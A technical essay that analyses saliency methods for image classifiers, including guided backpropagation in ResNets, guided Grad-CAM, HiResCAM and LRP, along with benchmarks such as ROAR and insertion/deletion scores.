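$$h'=h+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s\odot h+t)\big)$$

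where $s$ and $t$ are the scale and shift of each channel. The guided signal at its input is

$$R=R'+s\odot m_1\odot\max\!\Big(0,\;W_1^{T}\big(m_2\odot\max(0,W_2^{T}R')\big)\Big)$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ the forward masks of the two ReLUs. Everything inside the outer $\max$ comes out as zero or more. If a channel's scale is positive, the block can only add to the signal in that channel; if the scale is negative, the block can only subtract. The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ affect how much it adds but can't turn the addition into a subtraction.

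For positive inputs, these two blocks compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-h)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h+0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3-\mathrm{ReLU}(h)\big)$$

Both examples have a derivative of 0.5 at $h=1$. Guided backpropagation gives 0.5 for the first but 1 for the second, because an extra ReLU in the second sets the signal of $-0.5$ to zero. Both have a skip connection, so a statement about guided backpropagation on "residual networks" needs to specify which kind.

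Skip connections might also help preserve differences between classes. With random weights, each backward ReLU makes the signals for different classes more similar. In a residual block, two signals with a cosine similarity of 0.32 keep that value along the skip connection, while the branch raises it to 0.49. If both routes carry equally strong signals, their sums have a cosine similarity of about 0.41. The outer ReLU of the block below raises this further, but only changes the signal where a negative signal from the branch outweighs the one from the skip connection. Differences between classes should then fade more slowly per ReLU than in a plain network. The benefit seems to be small in practice, since Sixt and colleagues found that guided maps of ResNet-50 depend as little on the chosen logit as those of VGG-16.

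### What the software computes

Residual networks also make it easier for software to apply the guided rule incorrectly. Captum applies the rule through hooks, which are functions that run during the backward pass. It attaches a hook to each PyTorch ReLU module, so it misses any ReLU that the model calls as a plain function.

In a residual block, the effect on the map depends on which ReLU the program misses. In the ten-block chain with $W_2=-0.5$, if the program misses all the inner ReLUs, each block multiplies the gradient by $1-0.5$, so the map shows the true gradient of 0.001. If it misses only the outer ones, the guided value stays at 1. A reader can't tell from the map whether the program missed any ReLUs.

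The torchvision ResNets use ReLU modules throughout, so they meet the condition in Captum's warning. But each block creates a single ReLU module and calls it twice in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, or three times in ResNet-50 and the deeper versions. The last call comes after the addition. ResNet-50 therefore has 17 ReLU modules but applies a ReLU 49 times in one forward pass, and a correct program has to modify all 49.

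Captum's warning does not mention reused modules. Its hook rectifies whatever signal it receives and uses no stored activations, so reuse should do no harm if the hook runs for every call. The risk is greater in programs that save each ReLU's input on the module, because the second call overwrites the input saved by the first. The backward pass may then apply the outer ReLU's mask to the inner ones. SignXAI, another library of explanation methods, avoids this problem with a custom ReLU function that saves its input separately for each call.

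In the PyTorch forum thread *Guided backprop*, a user asked whether using one ReLU module for every layer would be a problem and how to find out. One check is to count how often the hook runs, which should be 49 times for one image in ResNet-50. Another is to give every ReLU call its own module, which does not change the network's output, and confirm that the map also stays the same.

The guided rule also has no settled meaning for other activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which are smooth alternatives to the ReLU that let some negative values through. They have no forward mask of ones and zeros to apply, and the order of the steps matters. With a ReLU, a program can rectify the signal before or after multiplying it by the derivative and get the same result. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, giving $t/(1+e^{-t})$, and its derivative at $t=-2$ is about $-0.09$. At that point,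 a signal of $-1$ becomes 0 if the program rectifies first, but about $+0.09$ if it rectifies afterwards.

Captum's guided backpropagation function attaches hooks only to ReLUs, so for a network that uses only GELU or SiLU, it returns the ordinary gradient map. It still prints a notice about setting hooks on ReLU activations, because it prints this before it looks for any ReLUs.

### The pictures from ResNet-50

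Nie and colleagues did most of their experiments on VGG-16, but in an appendix they computed maps for ResNet-50, with both random and trained weights, from their photograph of a tabby cat. They describe the results as very similar to those for VGG-16, apart from extra grid-like textures. They conjecture that the skip connections cause these textures, but they leave the analysis to future work.

The averaging argument of Nie and colleagues predicts this general likeness. ResNet-50 begins with an ordinary convolution of 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, followed by a ReLU and then all the residual blocks. In the backward pass, the signal therefore goes through every residual block before it reaches this ReLU and these filters, and the step that turns positive signals back into image patches is the same as in a plain network. Nie and colleagues used filters of the same size in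 their small random network.

Their explanation for the trained VGG-16 does not carry over so easily. It relies on nearly identical guided maps for the units of that network's lowest fully connected layer. ResNet-50 has no such layer, only the linear layer that turns the averages of 2,048 feature maps into logits. The corresponding formula is

$$B^c\approx\sum_{k=1}^{2048}\max(0,w^c_k)\,M_k(x)$$

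where $w^c_k$ is the weight from feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $M_k(x)$ is the guided map obtained by starting from that feature map's average. The sum is approximate because rectifying a total differs from rectifying its parts. For the argument to work, the 2,048 maps $M_k$ would have to look alike. There is reason to doubt this, since the last feature maps respond to different things in different places, and Grad-CAM relies on that to separate a cat from a dog. The similar weight histograms that Nie and colleagues found for two VGG-16 units have no bearing on it.

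Something else must then make the maps of different classes similar in ResNet-50, and it probably acts in the layers below the last feature maps. Repeated rectification may be the cause, but the calculation that supports this assumes random weights.

The torchvision code suggests a more specific cause of the grid than skip connections in general. Three of the skip connections in ResNet-50 halve the resolution with a 1 by 1 convolution that moves two positions at a time, so it reads only one position in every four. In the backward pass, it returns signal only to that position. The branch fills the gaps unevenly, because torchvision halves the resolution there with a 3 by 3 convolution whose overlapping windows cover some positions once and others two or four times. According to a comment in the code, the original design halved the resolution in a 1 by 1 convolution on the branch as well. In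 that design, both routes return signal to the same quarter of the positions, and the rest receive none.

The blocks further down can preserve such a pattern because their skip connections pass it on unblurred, even though their convolutions spread it over neighbouring positions. The earliest of the three resolution changes would leave a grid with a spacing of 8 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. In this account, the grid comes from the steps of two rather than from the addition or the backward ReLU, which is still consistent with the conjecture that skip connections are involved. The true gradient should then contain the grid too, although noise may hide it. One could test this by training a ResNet that averages neighbouring positions before each of the three convolutions and checking whether the texture disappears.

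### A rule made for the addition

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, write that residual connections create "multiple non linear relevance pathways" which the usual LRP procedure cannot handle. A skip connection is itself linear, however. Elsewhere they narrow the claim to skip connections that resize their input, and say that the original LRP works for those that copy it. Their claim is not about guided backpropagation, which they list among the standard methods that others have applied successfully to networks with skip connections.

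LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance, the share of the output it assigns to each unit, where the skip connection and the branch meet. Let $h_s$ be the value that arrives by the skip connection, $h_m$ the value from the branch, and $R$ the relevance of their sum. Otsuki and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute values:

$$R_s=R\,\frac{|h_s|}{|h_s|+|h_m|},\qquad R_m=R\,\frac{|h_m|}{|h_s|+|h_m|}$$

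If the skip connection contributes 3 and the branch contributes 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance $R$. The two shares always add up to $R$. This property is called conservation, and guided backpropagation lacks it.

Conserving relevance is enough to correct the ten-block example. The two chains contribute 0.001 and 1 to the final sum, so they receive relevance in that proportion, and no block in the first chain can pass back more than it receives. The guided pass instead starts both chains with a signal of 1, and the first chain loses none of it.

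A weakness of this rule is that it ignores signs. If the skip connection supplies 3 and the branch $-2$, the branch lowers the sum to 1, yet the rule assigns the branch 40% of the relevance, with a positive sign. In the other layers, Otsuki and colleagues distribute relevance through positive weights only, so their method multiplies only by non-negative numbers from the logit down. Sixt and colleagues showed that long products of this kind can make maps nearly the same for every class. Otsuki and colleagues scored their maps only for the class to which each image belongs, so whether this happens with their method is an open question.

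In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) attribute the poor maps of basic LRP mainly to division by small numbers. The basic rule divides each input's contribution to a unit by the sum of all contributions, so the quotients become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Their version divides by the number of inputs instead, which preserves the total relevance only up to a factor. It avoids small divisors everywhere except at the skip connections of ResNets. They also found the basic rule's results disappointing on VGG-16, a network without skip connections.

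### Scores on ResNet-50

Otsuki and colleagues compared their method with others, including guided backpropagation, on two ResNet-50 networks. One classified ImageNet photographs and the other classified the 200 bird species in the CUB collection, and they used 1,000 images from each dataset. For the insertion score, they started from a blank image and restored the pixels in order of their rank in the map, highest first, recording the network's probability for the correct class as they went. For the deletion score, they started from the complete image and removed the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the probability curve, in effect the average probability along the way. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so the overall score is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

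| Method | CUB: insertion | CUB: deletion | CUB: overall | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | ImageNet: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 | −0.7 |
| Earlier LRP | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.8 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
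| LRP with the new rule | 59.5 | 1.4 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 |

All values are percentages, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

The table gives no sign that the backward ReLU is especially harmful in residual networks. Guided backpropagation scores far below Grad-CAM, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT score even lower on both collections. Integrated gradients uses true gradients and has no backward ReLU, so it should score higher than guided backpropagation if the backward ReLU were the problem. The occlusion test of Binder and colleagues also put guided backpropagation ahead of integrated gradients.

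Nearly all of the gap comes from the insertion score. On deletion, guided backpropagation beats Grad-CAM on both collections and equals the new rule on CUB. The insertion test may put maps made of fine lines at a disadvantage, whatever they reveal about the network. A classifier trained on whole photographs does not recognize a bird in scattered pixels on a blank background, whereas a compact patch from a Grad-CAM map might contain the head. Similarly, removing scattered pixels can ruin a prediction even if those pixels were not important, which would lower the deletion score. The comparison does not include a random order of pixels, which would show how much of each score depends on the pattern alone.

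Another experiment by Otsuki and colleagues supports this suspicion. They round the values of their finished map to eight levels, which adds no information about the network. In one version of their method, which sends no relevance through skip connections that copy their input, judging by the matching scores, rounding raised the overall score on ImageNet from 37.6 to 51.0. Rounding may have raised the score because it creates many ties, and a program that breaks ties by position will insert neighbouring pixels together.

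Treating the skip connections correctly made less difference. The version that ignored most of them had an overall score of 51.0, already far above the earlier LRP's 1.1. When Otsuki and colleagues also sent relevance through the connections it had ignored, the score rose to 54.5 with the proportional split and to 51.7 with an equal one. Much of the improvement over the earlier LRP must therefore come from the rounding and the other propagation rules. The division by small numbers that Nyiri and Gibaru describe may explain part of the earlier method's low score, if the baseline used the basic rule.

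Kaiming He and colleagues trained 18-layer plain and residual networks for the original ResNet paper. The two have the same layout apart from the skip connections and reached about the same accuracy. Computing guided maps for both, with the same images and pairs of classes, would show how much the skip connections change class sensitivity. Comparing VGG-16 with ResNet-50 would not isolate this effect, because those networks also differ in depth, normalization and final layers. The true gradient would be needed as a control in each network, because skip connections change it too.

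A method from Wu and colleagues could separate the contributions of the skip connections and the residual branches within a single trained ResNet. During the backward pass, they multiply the derivative of each branch by a factor between 0 and 1 and leave the skip connection unchanged. Using a factor near 0 with guided backpropagation would show what the skip connections contribute by themselves. If the map kept its sharp outlines and still did not respond to the class, the branches could not be the main source of either property.

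## Whether multiplying by Grad-CAM repairs guided backpropagation

Guided Grad-CAM changes with the class and keeps the crisp outlines of guided backpropagation, as Selvaraju and colleagues intended. But it distinguishes classes no more finely than Grad-CAM does, because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation and is no more specific to the class after the multiplication than before.

### What the multiplication changes

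Suppose that the guided map is exactly the same for "cat" and "dog". Let $B_p$ be its value at pixel $p$, and $L^c_p$ the enlarged Grad-CAM value there. Wherever these values are not zero,

$$\frac{G^{\text{cat}}_p}{G^{\text{dog}}_p}=\frac{L^{\text{cat}}_p\,B_p}{L^{\text{dog}}_p\,B_p}=\frac{L^{\text{cat}}_p}{L^{\text{dog}}_p}$$

Both products contain the same guided backpropagation value as a factor, so any difference between them comes from Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has only 49 values for a 224 by 224 pixel image, one for each block of 32 by 32 pixels.

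In an example that ignores the smooth blending between these cells, one cell contains a cat and another contains a dog. Grad-CAM gives the cat's cell 0.9 and the dog's cell 0.1 for "cat", and the reverse for "dog".

| Pixel | Guided value, both classes | Product for "cat" | Product for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's cell, pixel 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cat's cell, pixel 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
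| Dog's cell, pixel 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Dog's cell, pixel 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Changing the class makes the cat's whole cell nine times brighter or darker, but pixel 2 stays four times as bright as pixel 1. Blending between cells makes this scaling change gradually from one cell to the next, but it can't add or remove a stripe.

Multiplying by Grad-CAM therefore does not correct errors that guided backpropagation makes inside a cell. If guided backpropagation wrongly gives an input a value of zero, the product is also zero, whatever the Grad-CAM value. Two inputs in the same cell that it wrongly shows as equally bright, as in the chains of ten residual blocks, stay equally bright.

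Viewers can easily take the detail in a guided Grad-CAM map as evidence for the class, because the map does change with the class. The map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's ears, eyes and stripes but not the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues encourage this reading by pointing out that the map highlights the stripes, which matter for recognising a tiger cat. But if the guided backpropagation maps are the same for both classes, the guided Grad-CAM map for "boxer" contains the same stripes, only too dark to notice. Comparing "tiger cat" with another breed of cat would be a better test. Grad-CAM would probably highlight the cells covering the cat for both breeds, and both guided Grad-CAM maps would then show the stripes, whether or not the network used them to tell the breeds apart.

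Descriptions of the method tend to blur this distinction. The review *Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Based on Visual Explanation in Digestive Endoscopy* credits guided Grad-CAM with detailed insight into the features that influence a decision. Ragonesi and colleagues write that it inherits spatial precision from guided backpropagation and class discrimination from Grad-CAM. It does inherit both, but in most networks the class discrimination has a much lower resolution. Their heart-rhythm network is an exception, because its Grad-CAM map has as many values as the input and so can change the fine pattern too.

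To test how much class information the detail carries in a given network, one can multiply the Grad-CAM map for "cat" by the guided map for "dog" and compare the result with the ordinary product for "cat". If the two look the same, the detail carries no information about the class. Sixt and colleagues measured similarity scores near 1 between guided maps of different logits, which suggests that the two products would usually look the same.

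### What Grad-CAM contributes

The coarse factor has a solid basis in networks like ResNet-50, which average each of their last feature maps and apply one linear layer. With $w^c_k$ the weight from feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ a constant, the logit is

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=b_c+\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the class activation map at one cell. Divided by $Z$, it is the exact amount the cell adds to the logit, and the 49 amounts plus the constant sum to the logit. The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging it over positions doesn't change it. Grad-CAM's map is therefore the class activation map, rescaled and passed through a ReLU, so a bright cell raised the logit.

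In plainer networks, the evidence that Grad-CAM locates the class is empirical. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the brightest region of VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps and got a localization error of 56.51% on ImageNet, compared with 61.12% for boxes from the gradient map. Both error rates include the 30.38% of images that the network misclassified, so about 62% of the Grad-CAM boxes were right for correctly classified images. In one photograph of a toilet seat and a dog, the network predicted "toilet seat" and guided Grad-CAM showed only the seat.

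However, the product no longer shows exactly how much each cell adds to the logit. Suppose that two cells add 6 and 3, and that their average guided values are 0.1 and 0.4 because the first cell is smooth and the second is full of texture. The products are 0.6 and 1.2, so the cell that contributed less looks twice as important as the other.

Grad-CAM's map also omits negative contributions to the logit, because a ReLU sets them to zero. Two cells that contribute 5 and −4 produce the same map as two that contribute 5 and 0, though the first pair adds 1 to the logit and the second adds 5. Scaling for display then removes the map's overall magnitude. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and each animal less than $10^{-16}$. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals. They count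 this as robustness, which is fair, but it also means that a well-placed map doesn't show that the network gives the class a high probability.

Enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image assumes that each cell's value comes mainly from the block of pixels beneath it. This is a reasonable approximation, but each cell in the last layer of torchvision's ResNet-50 can respond to a region 427 pixels wide, which for most cells covers the whole image. A bright cell over grass may therefore get its value from the cat next to it.

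### Averaged gradients can misplace the evidence

Without the pooling step, Grad-CAM loses its exact basis. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to the averaging of gradients. A network may weight the same feature differently at different positions, and Grad-CAM replaces all those weights by their mean. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before it adds up the feature maps:

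$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

For a network with one feature map, two positions and a single linear layer, the difference is easy to compute.

| Activations | Weights at the two positions | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (3, −1) | (6, −4) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 3) |
| (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |

HiResCAM gives the true contributions in all three rows. In the first row, Grad-CAM is brightest at the position that lowers the score. In the second, it is brightest at a position the network ignores. The two methods agree in the third row, where the weights are equal, as they always are with average pooling.

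*Explainable Machine Learning for Tower-Radar Monitoring of Wind Turbine Blades* defends the product by claiming that Grad-CAM satisfies the axioms that guided backpropagation breaks. The second row is also a counterexample to this claim. If the feature map is a copy of the image, the second position is an input with no effect on the output. The axioms therefore require its attribution to be zero, but Grad-CAM gives it 3.

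Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM shows each location's contribution when a network ends in one fully connected layer and the method uses the last convolutional layer. To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on photographs, they had to remove average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, because otherwise the two methods would have produced identical maps. In the modified networks, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 kinds of object in the collection.

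People nevertheless preferred Grad-CAM's maps. Draelos and Carin showed Mechanical Turk workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs from the ResNet. For dogs, workers judged Grad-CAM more focused on the dog in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%, and the results were similar for most other classes. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects, by 31.8% to 29.1%. Its blobs tend to spread beyond the locations the network used, and objects tend to be bigger than those locations. As Draelos and Carin argue, overlap with the object is therefore the wrong measure of an explanation. For example, if a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map should mark the tracks.

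The same spreading seems more harmful in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the lungs. Guided Grad-CAM would have added sharp outlines to the wrong regions.

This objection does not apply to Grad-CAM at the last layer of a standard ResNet, but it does apply to VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for most of their guided Grad-CAM examples. HiResCAM has no guarantee for VGG-16 either, because the network has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them.

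### Why a finer grid does not help

Grad-CAM can be computed at any convolutional layer, so using an earlier layer gives a finer grid than 7 by 7. For the same image, the earlier stages of a ResNet have grids of 14 by 14, 28 by 28 and 56 by 56.

Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps at different layers of a 200-layer ResNet. At the last convolutional layer and throughout the last group of residual blocks, the maps located the cat and the dog correctly. In earlier groups, which have finer grids, they failed to locate the requested animal. The maps changed little between blocks within a group and much more where the resolution changed. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. This evidence consists of pictures rather than scores, but VGG-16 and AlexNet also gave worse maps at shallower layers.

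They attribute this to early layers, whose units cover small areas of the image and respond to local features. Averaging the gradients across positions probably makes the problem worse. A feature map for vertical edges may support "cat" at the whiskers and count against it at a fence, but Grad-CAM gives the map one weight for the whole image. With average pooling, that single weight is correct only at the last convolutional layer.

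HiResCAM avoids Grad-CAM's gradient averaging, but its guarantee also holds only at the last layer. When applied at the input pixels, it becomes the gradient multiplied by the image, which Draelos and Carin consider too noisy to separate classes. In 2020 they knew of no gradient-based method guaranteed to produce a class-specific map of only the locations the network uses, for every network and layer.

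### Checks against known locations

The best check on Grad-CAM is a task where the researcher knows in advance which part of the image carries the signal. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, built such tasks from about 45,000 brain scans. They trained three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50 to predict measurements specific to one brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. When they removed the structure from the scans, the predictions became almost worthless, which confirmed that the structure carried the signal.

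Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often missed the structure, although the same implementation did well on ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, was consistently accurate on the scans. Siegel and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failures to a mismatch between methods developed on photographs and the subtle, spread-out features of brain images. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also contribute. If the three-dimensional network shrinks its input 32-fold in each direction, as the ordinary ResNet-50 does, each grid cell covers 32,768 points of the scan, so a small structure can fit inside one cell.

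Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, compared several maps on colonoscopy images in which the outline of the polyp was known. On 172 images that their main network, an EfficientNet-B0, scored at 0.90 or higher, the brightest point fell outside the polyp in 50.6% of cases for Grad-CAM and 5.8% for HiResCAM. A fixed blob in the centre of the image missed in 47.1% of cases.

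Over nine trained networks of three designs, tested on the same 172 images, Grad-CAM's rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% and HiResCAM's from 2.3% to 65.7%, so the size of the gap is not a fixed property of the methods. The gap is also unexpected, because a standard EfficientNet-B0 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, which should make the two maps identical at its last feature maps. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco took the maps from "the final convolutional block", so unless the software is at fault, some further layer must lie between that point and the pooling. If so, choosing a layer slightly too early was enough to make Grad-CAM inexact.

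A peak on the polyp would not prove much about the class, because Eigen-CAM, which uses the feature maps but ignores the class, did best, with 4.1%. A peak off the polyp may also be correct. The network was trained almost entirely on polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, with only 19 ordinary ones among its training images, so it may well have responded to something other than the ordinary polyps in the test.

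### The product against its two factors

Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, scored guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and their product separately on two tasks. The first was to detect foreign objects, such as clips and buttons, in chest X-rays. The second was to detect the left ventricular outflow tract, a passage out of the heart, in heart scans of a type that should not show it when well planned. A map counted as correct if its brightest point fell within a small margin of the box that marked the target. The table gives the average share of correct maps over repeated training runs.

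| Task and network | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans, ResNet-50 | 15.2% | 54.7% | 32.5% |
| Heart scans, EfficientNet-B0 | 31.8% | 56.9% | 45.3% |
| X-rays, ResNet-34 | 64.0% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 59.5% | 77.1% | 78.4% |

On the heart scans, multiplying by the guided map made Grad-CAM considerably worse. This is probably because, as in the example with contributions of 6 and 3, a cell that contributes less can score higher if its texture is sharper. On the X-rays with ResNet-34, the product beat Grad-CAM by 10 points, but guided backpropagation alone did practically as well. The product never beats the better of its two factors by more than 1.3 points in any row.

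The ResNet rows are the cleaner evidence, because EfficientNet-B0 uses SiLU and its "guided" maps may really be ordinary gradient maps.

Guided backpropagation did well on the X-rays, and training contributed a good deal to this, since its score with completely random weights was only 16.0%. The hard edges of metal clips and buttons therefore do not seem enough to explain the result. Networks that learn to detect foreign objects presumably develop filters that respond to them, and the forward mask then keeps those regions. The test covered only one class per image, so it did not measure whether the guided detail would change for another class.

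Ozer and colleagues blurred all the maps slightly before scoring them. In a comparison on single trained networks, guided Grad-CAM found the target in 31.9% of heart scans with the blur and 5.1% without it. For X-rays, the figures were 64.0% and 25.6%. Grad-CAM alone stayed between 54% and 59% on both tasks. The single brightest pixel in guided Grad-CAM was therefore a poor guide to the target, even though the purpose of multiplying the two maps is to get pixel-level precision.

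### Showing Grad-CAM alone

The original human study measured what Grad-CAM adds to the guided map, but it didn't test Grad-CAM alone, so it can't show whether the guided map's detail helps a viewer. Selvaraju and colleagues did compare all three maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlations were 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for the product and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. On this measure too, Grad-CAM alone has nearly all of the product's advantage over guided backpropagation.

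Most people display Grad-CAM as a coloured layer over the photograph. Viewers can still see the cat's stripes, but the stripes are clearly part of the photograph, and the blurred colour shows how roughly Grad-CAM locates the evidence. In guided Grad-CAM, the stripes appear to come from the network. For a standard ResNet, the overlay alone is the better choice because each cell of the map before the final ReLU has an exact meaning, and the overlay doesn't look more precise than it is.

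## Whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction

Guided backpropagation does not measure how the output responds when a pixel changes, so researchers have to test separately whether the pixels it highlights matter to the prediction. They either remove the highest-ranked pixels or build a task in which they know beforehand which part of the image the network must use. Guided backpropagation does badly in removal tests that correct for the damage removal does to the image, but fairly well in the best-known task of the second kind.

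### Removing pixels adds edges

Removing a pixel means replacing its value, usually with a constant such as the average colour, and the replacement can itself change the prediction. Suppose a row of pixels on a plain wall all have the value 5, and we set four of them to 0. If the four are adjacent, the row gains two steps in brightness, one at each end of the gap, but if they are all separated, it gains eight. Edge filters respond to every step, and the ordinary photographs used to train the network don't contain such specks.

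A map made of thin lines therefore has an advantage in this test. Its top pixels are scattered, so removing them adds many false edges. They also lie on real edges, so removing them destroys contrast that the early filters need. Both effects can lower the score even if the choice between classes did not depend on those edges. This may partly explain guided backpropagation's good deletion scores on ResNet-50, and perhaps some of its lead in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, although that test blurred whole patches, which added fewer edges.

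Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

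### Removing pixels and training again

Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds on this result:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

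A better map makes the accuracy fall sooner. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. They trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The table gives the percentage accuracy for two of these datasets.

| Ranking | ImageNet: 10% removed | ImageNet: 50% | ImageNet: 90% | Birdsnap: 10% removed | Birdsnap: 50% | Birdsnap: 90% |
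|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 60.11 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 59.73 | 56.30 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 62.12 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 64.79 | 64.12 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 58.47 | 55.47 | 59.76 |

At 30% and above, guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on all three collections. At 10% it did slightly better on all three, although the paper's main text says it did worse at every level. The backward ReLU can't be the main cause of the poor results, because the gradient and integrated gradients don't use it and also did worse than the random ranking. Guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

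Part of the trouble is that Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, and a finished guided map can contain negative values. A strongly negative pixel therefore ranked last, behind pixels with a value of zero. When they squared the values before ranking, so that only size counted, all three methods did slightly better than chance. For guided backpropagation with 90% of the pixels removed, squaring improved the result by 8.43 percentage points.

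Hooker and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they also added noise to 15 copies of each image, squared the copies' guided maps and averaged them. With 90% of the pixels removed according to this ranking, accuracy on Birdsnap fell to 5.21%, compared with 38.12% for random removal. They noticed that removing pixels this way tended to remove whole objects, which fits with the earlier evidence that the forward mask picks out the main object. The guided signal locates the bird, but the fine pattern of a single map is a poor guide to which of its pixels matter.

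Smoothness alone seems to improve a map's score in this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that with guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps gave it an advantage, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and that method's score rose to a level similar to Grad-CAM's.

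ROAR is also limited, whichever map it tests, because the retrained network may find the removed information in neighbouring pixels. If the original network identified a bird's species by the outline of its beak, the retrained one could identify it by the colour just inside the outline, and accuracy would not fall. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining pixels can replace the removed ones, which is only indirect evidence of what the original network used.

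### The shape of the gap

On Birdsnap, accuracy with guided backpropagation rose from 55.47% to 59.76% as the share of removed pixels went from 50% to 90%. Removing more pixels cannot add content to an image, so the pattern of the remaining pixels probably revealed the species, and did so more clearly when fewer were left. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already warned that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue.

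Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this leak affects the score. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after removal. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is the amount, in bits, that the altered image tells about the class, and it limits how accurate a retrained network can be. It splits up as

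$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information leaked by the mask's shape.

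Suppose a task has two equally common classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", and a map marks the object perfectly. Removing the marked pixels leaves an empty scene with a grey gap on one side. The remaining pixels hold no information about the class, but the position of the gap provides the one bit needed to identify it, so a retrained network is right every time. Under ROAR, that accuracy would mean that the removed pixels did not matter.

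To see whether this happens with real maps, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on complete images.

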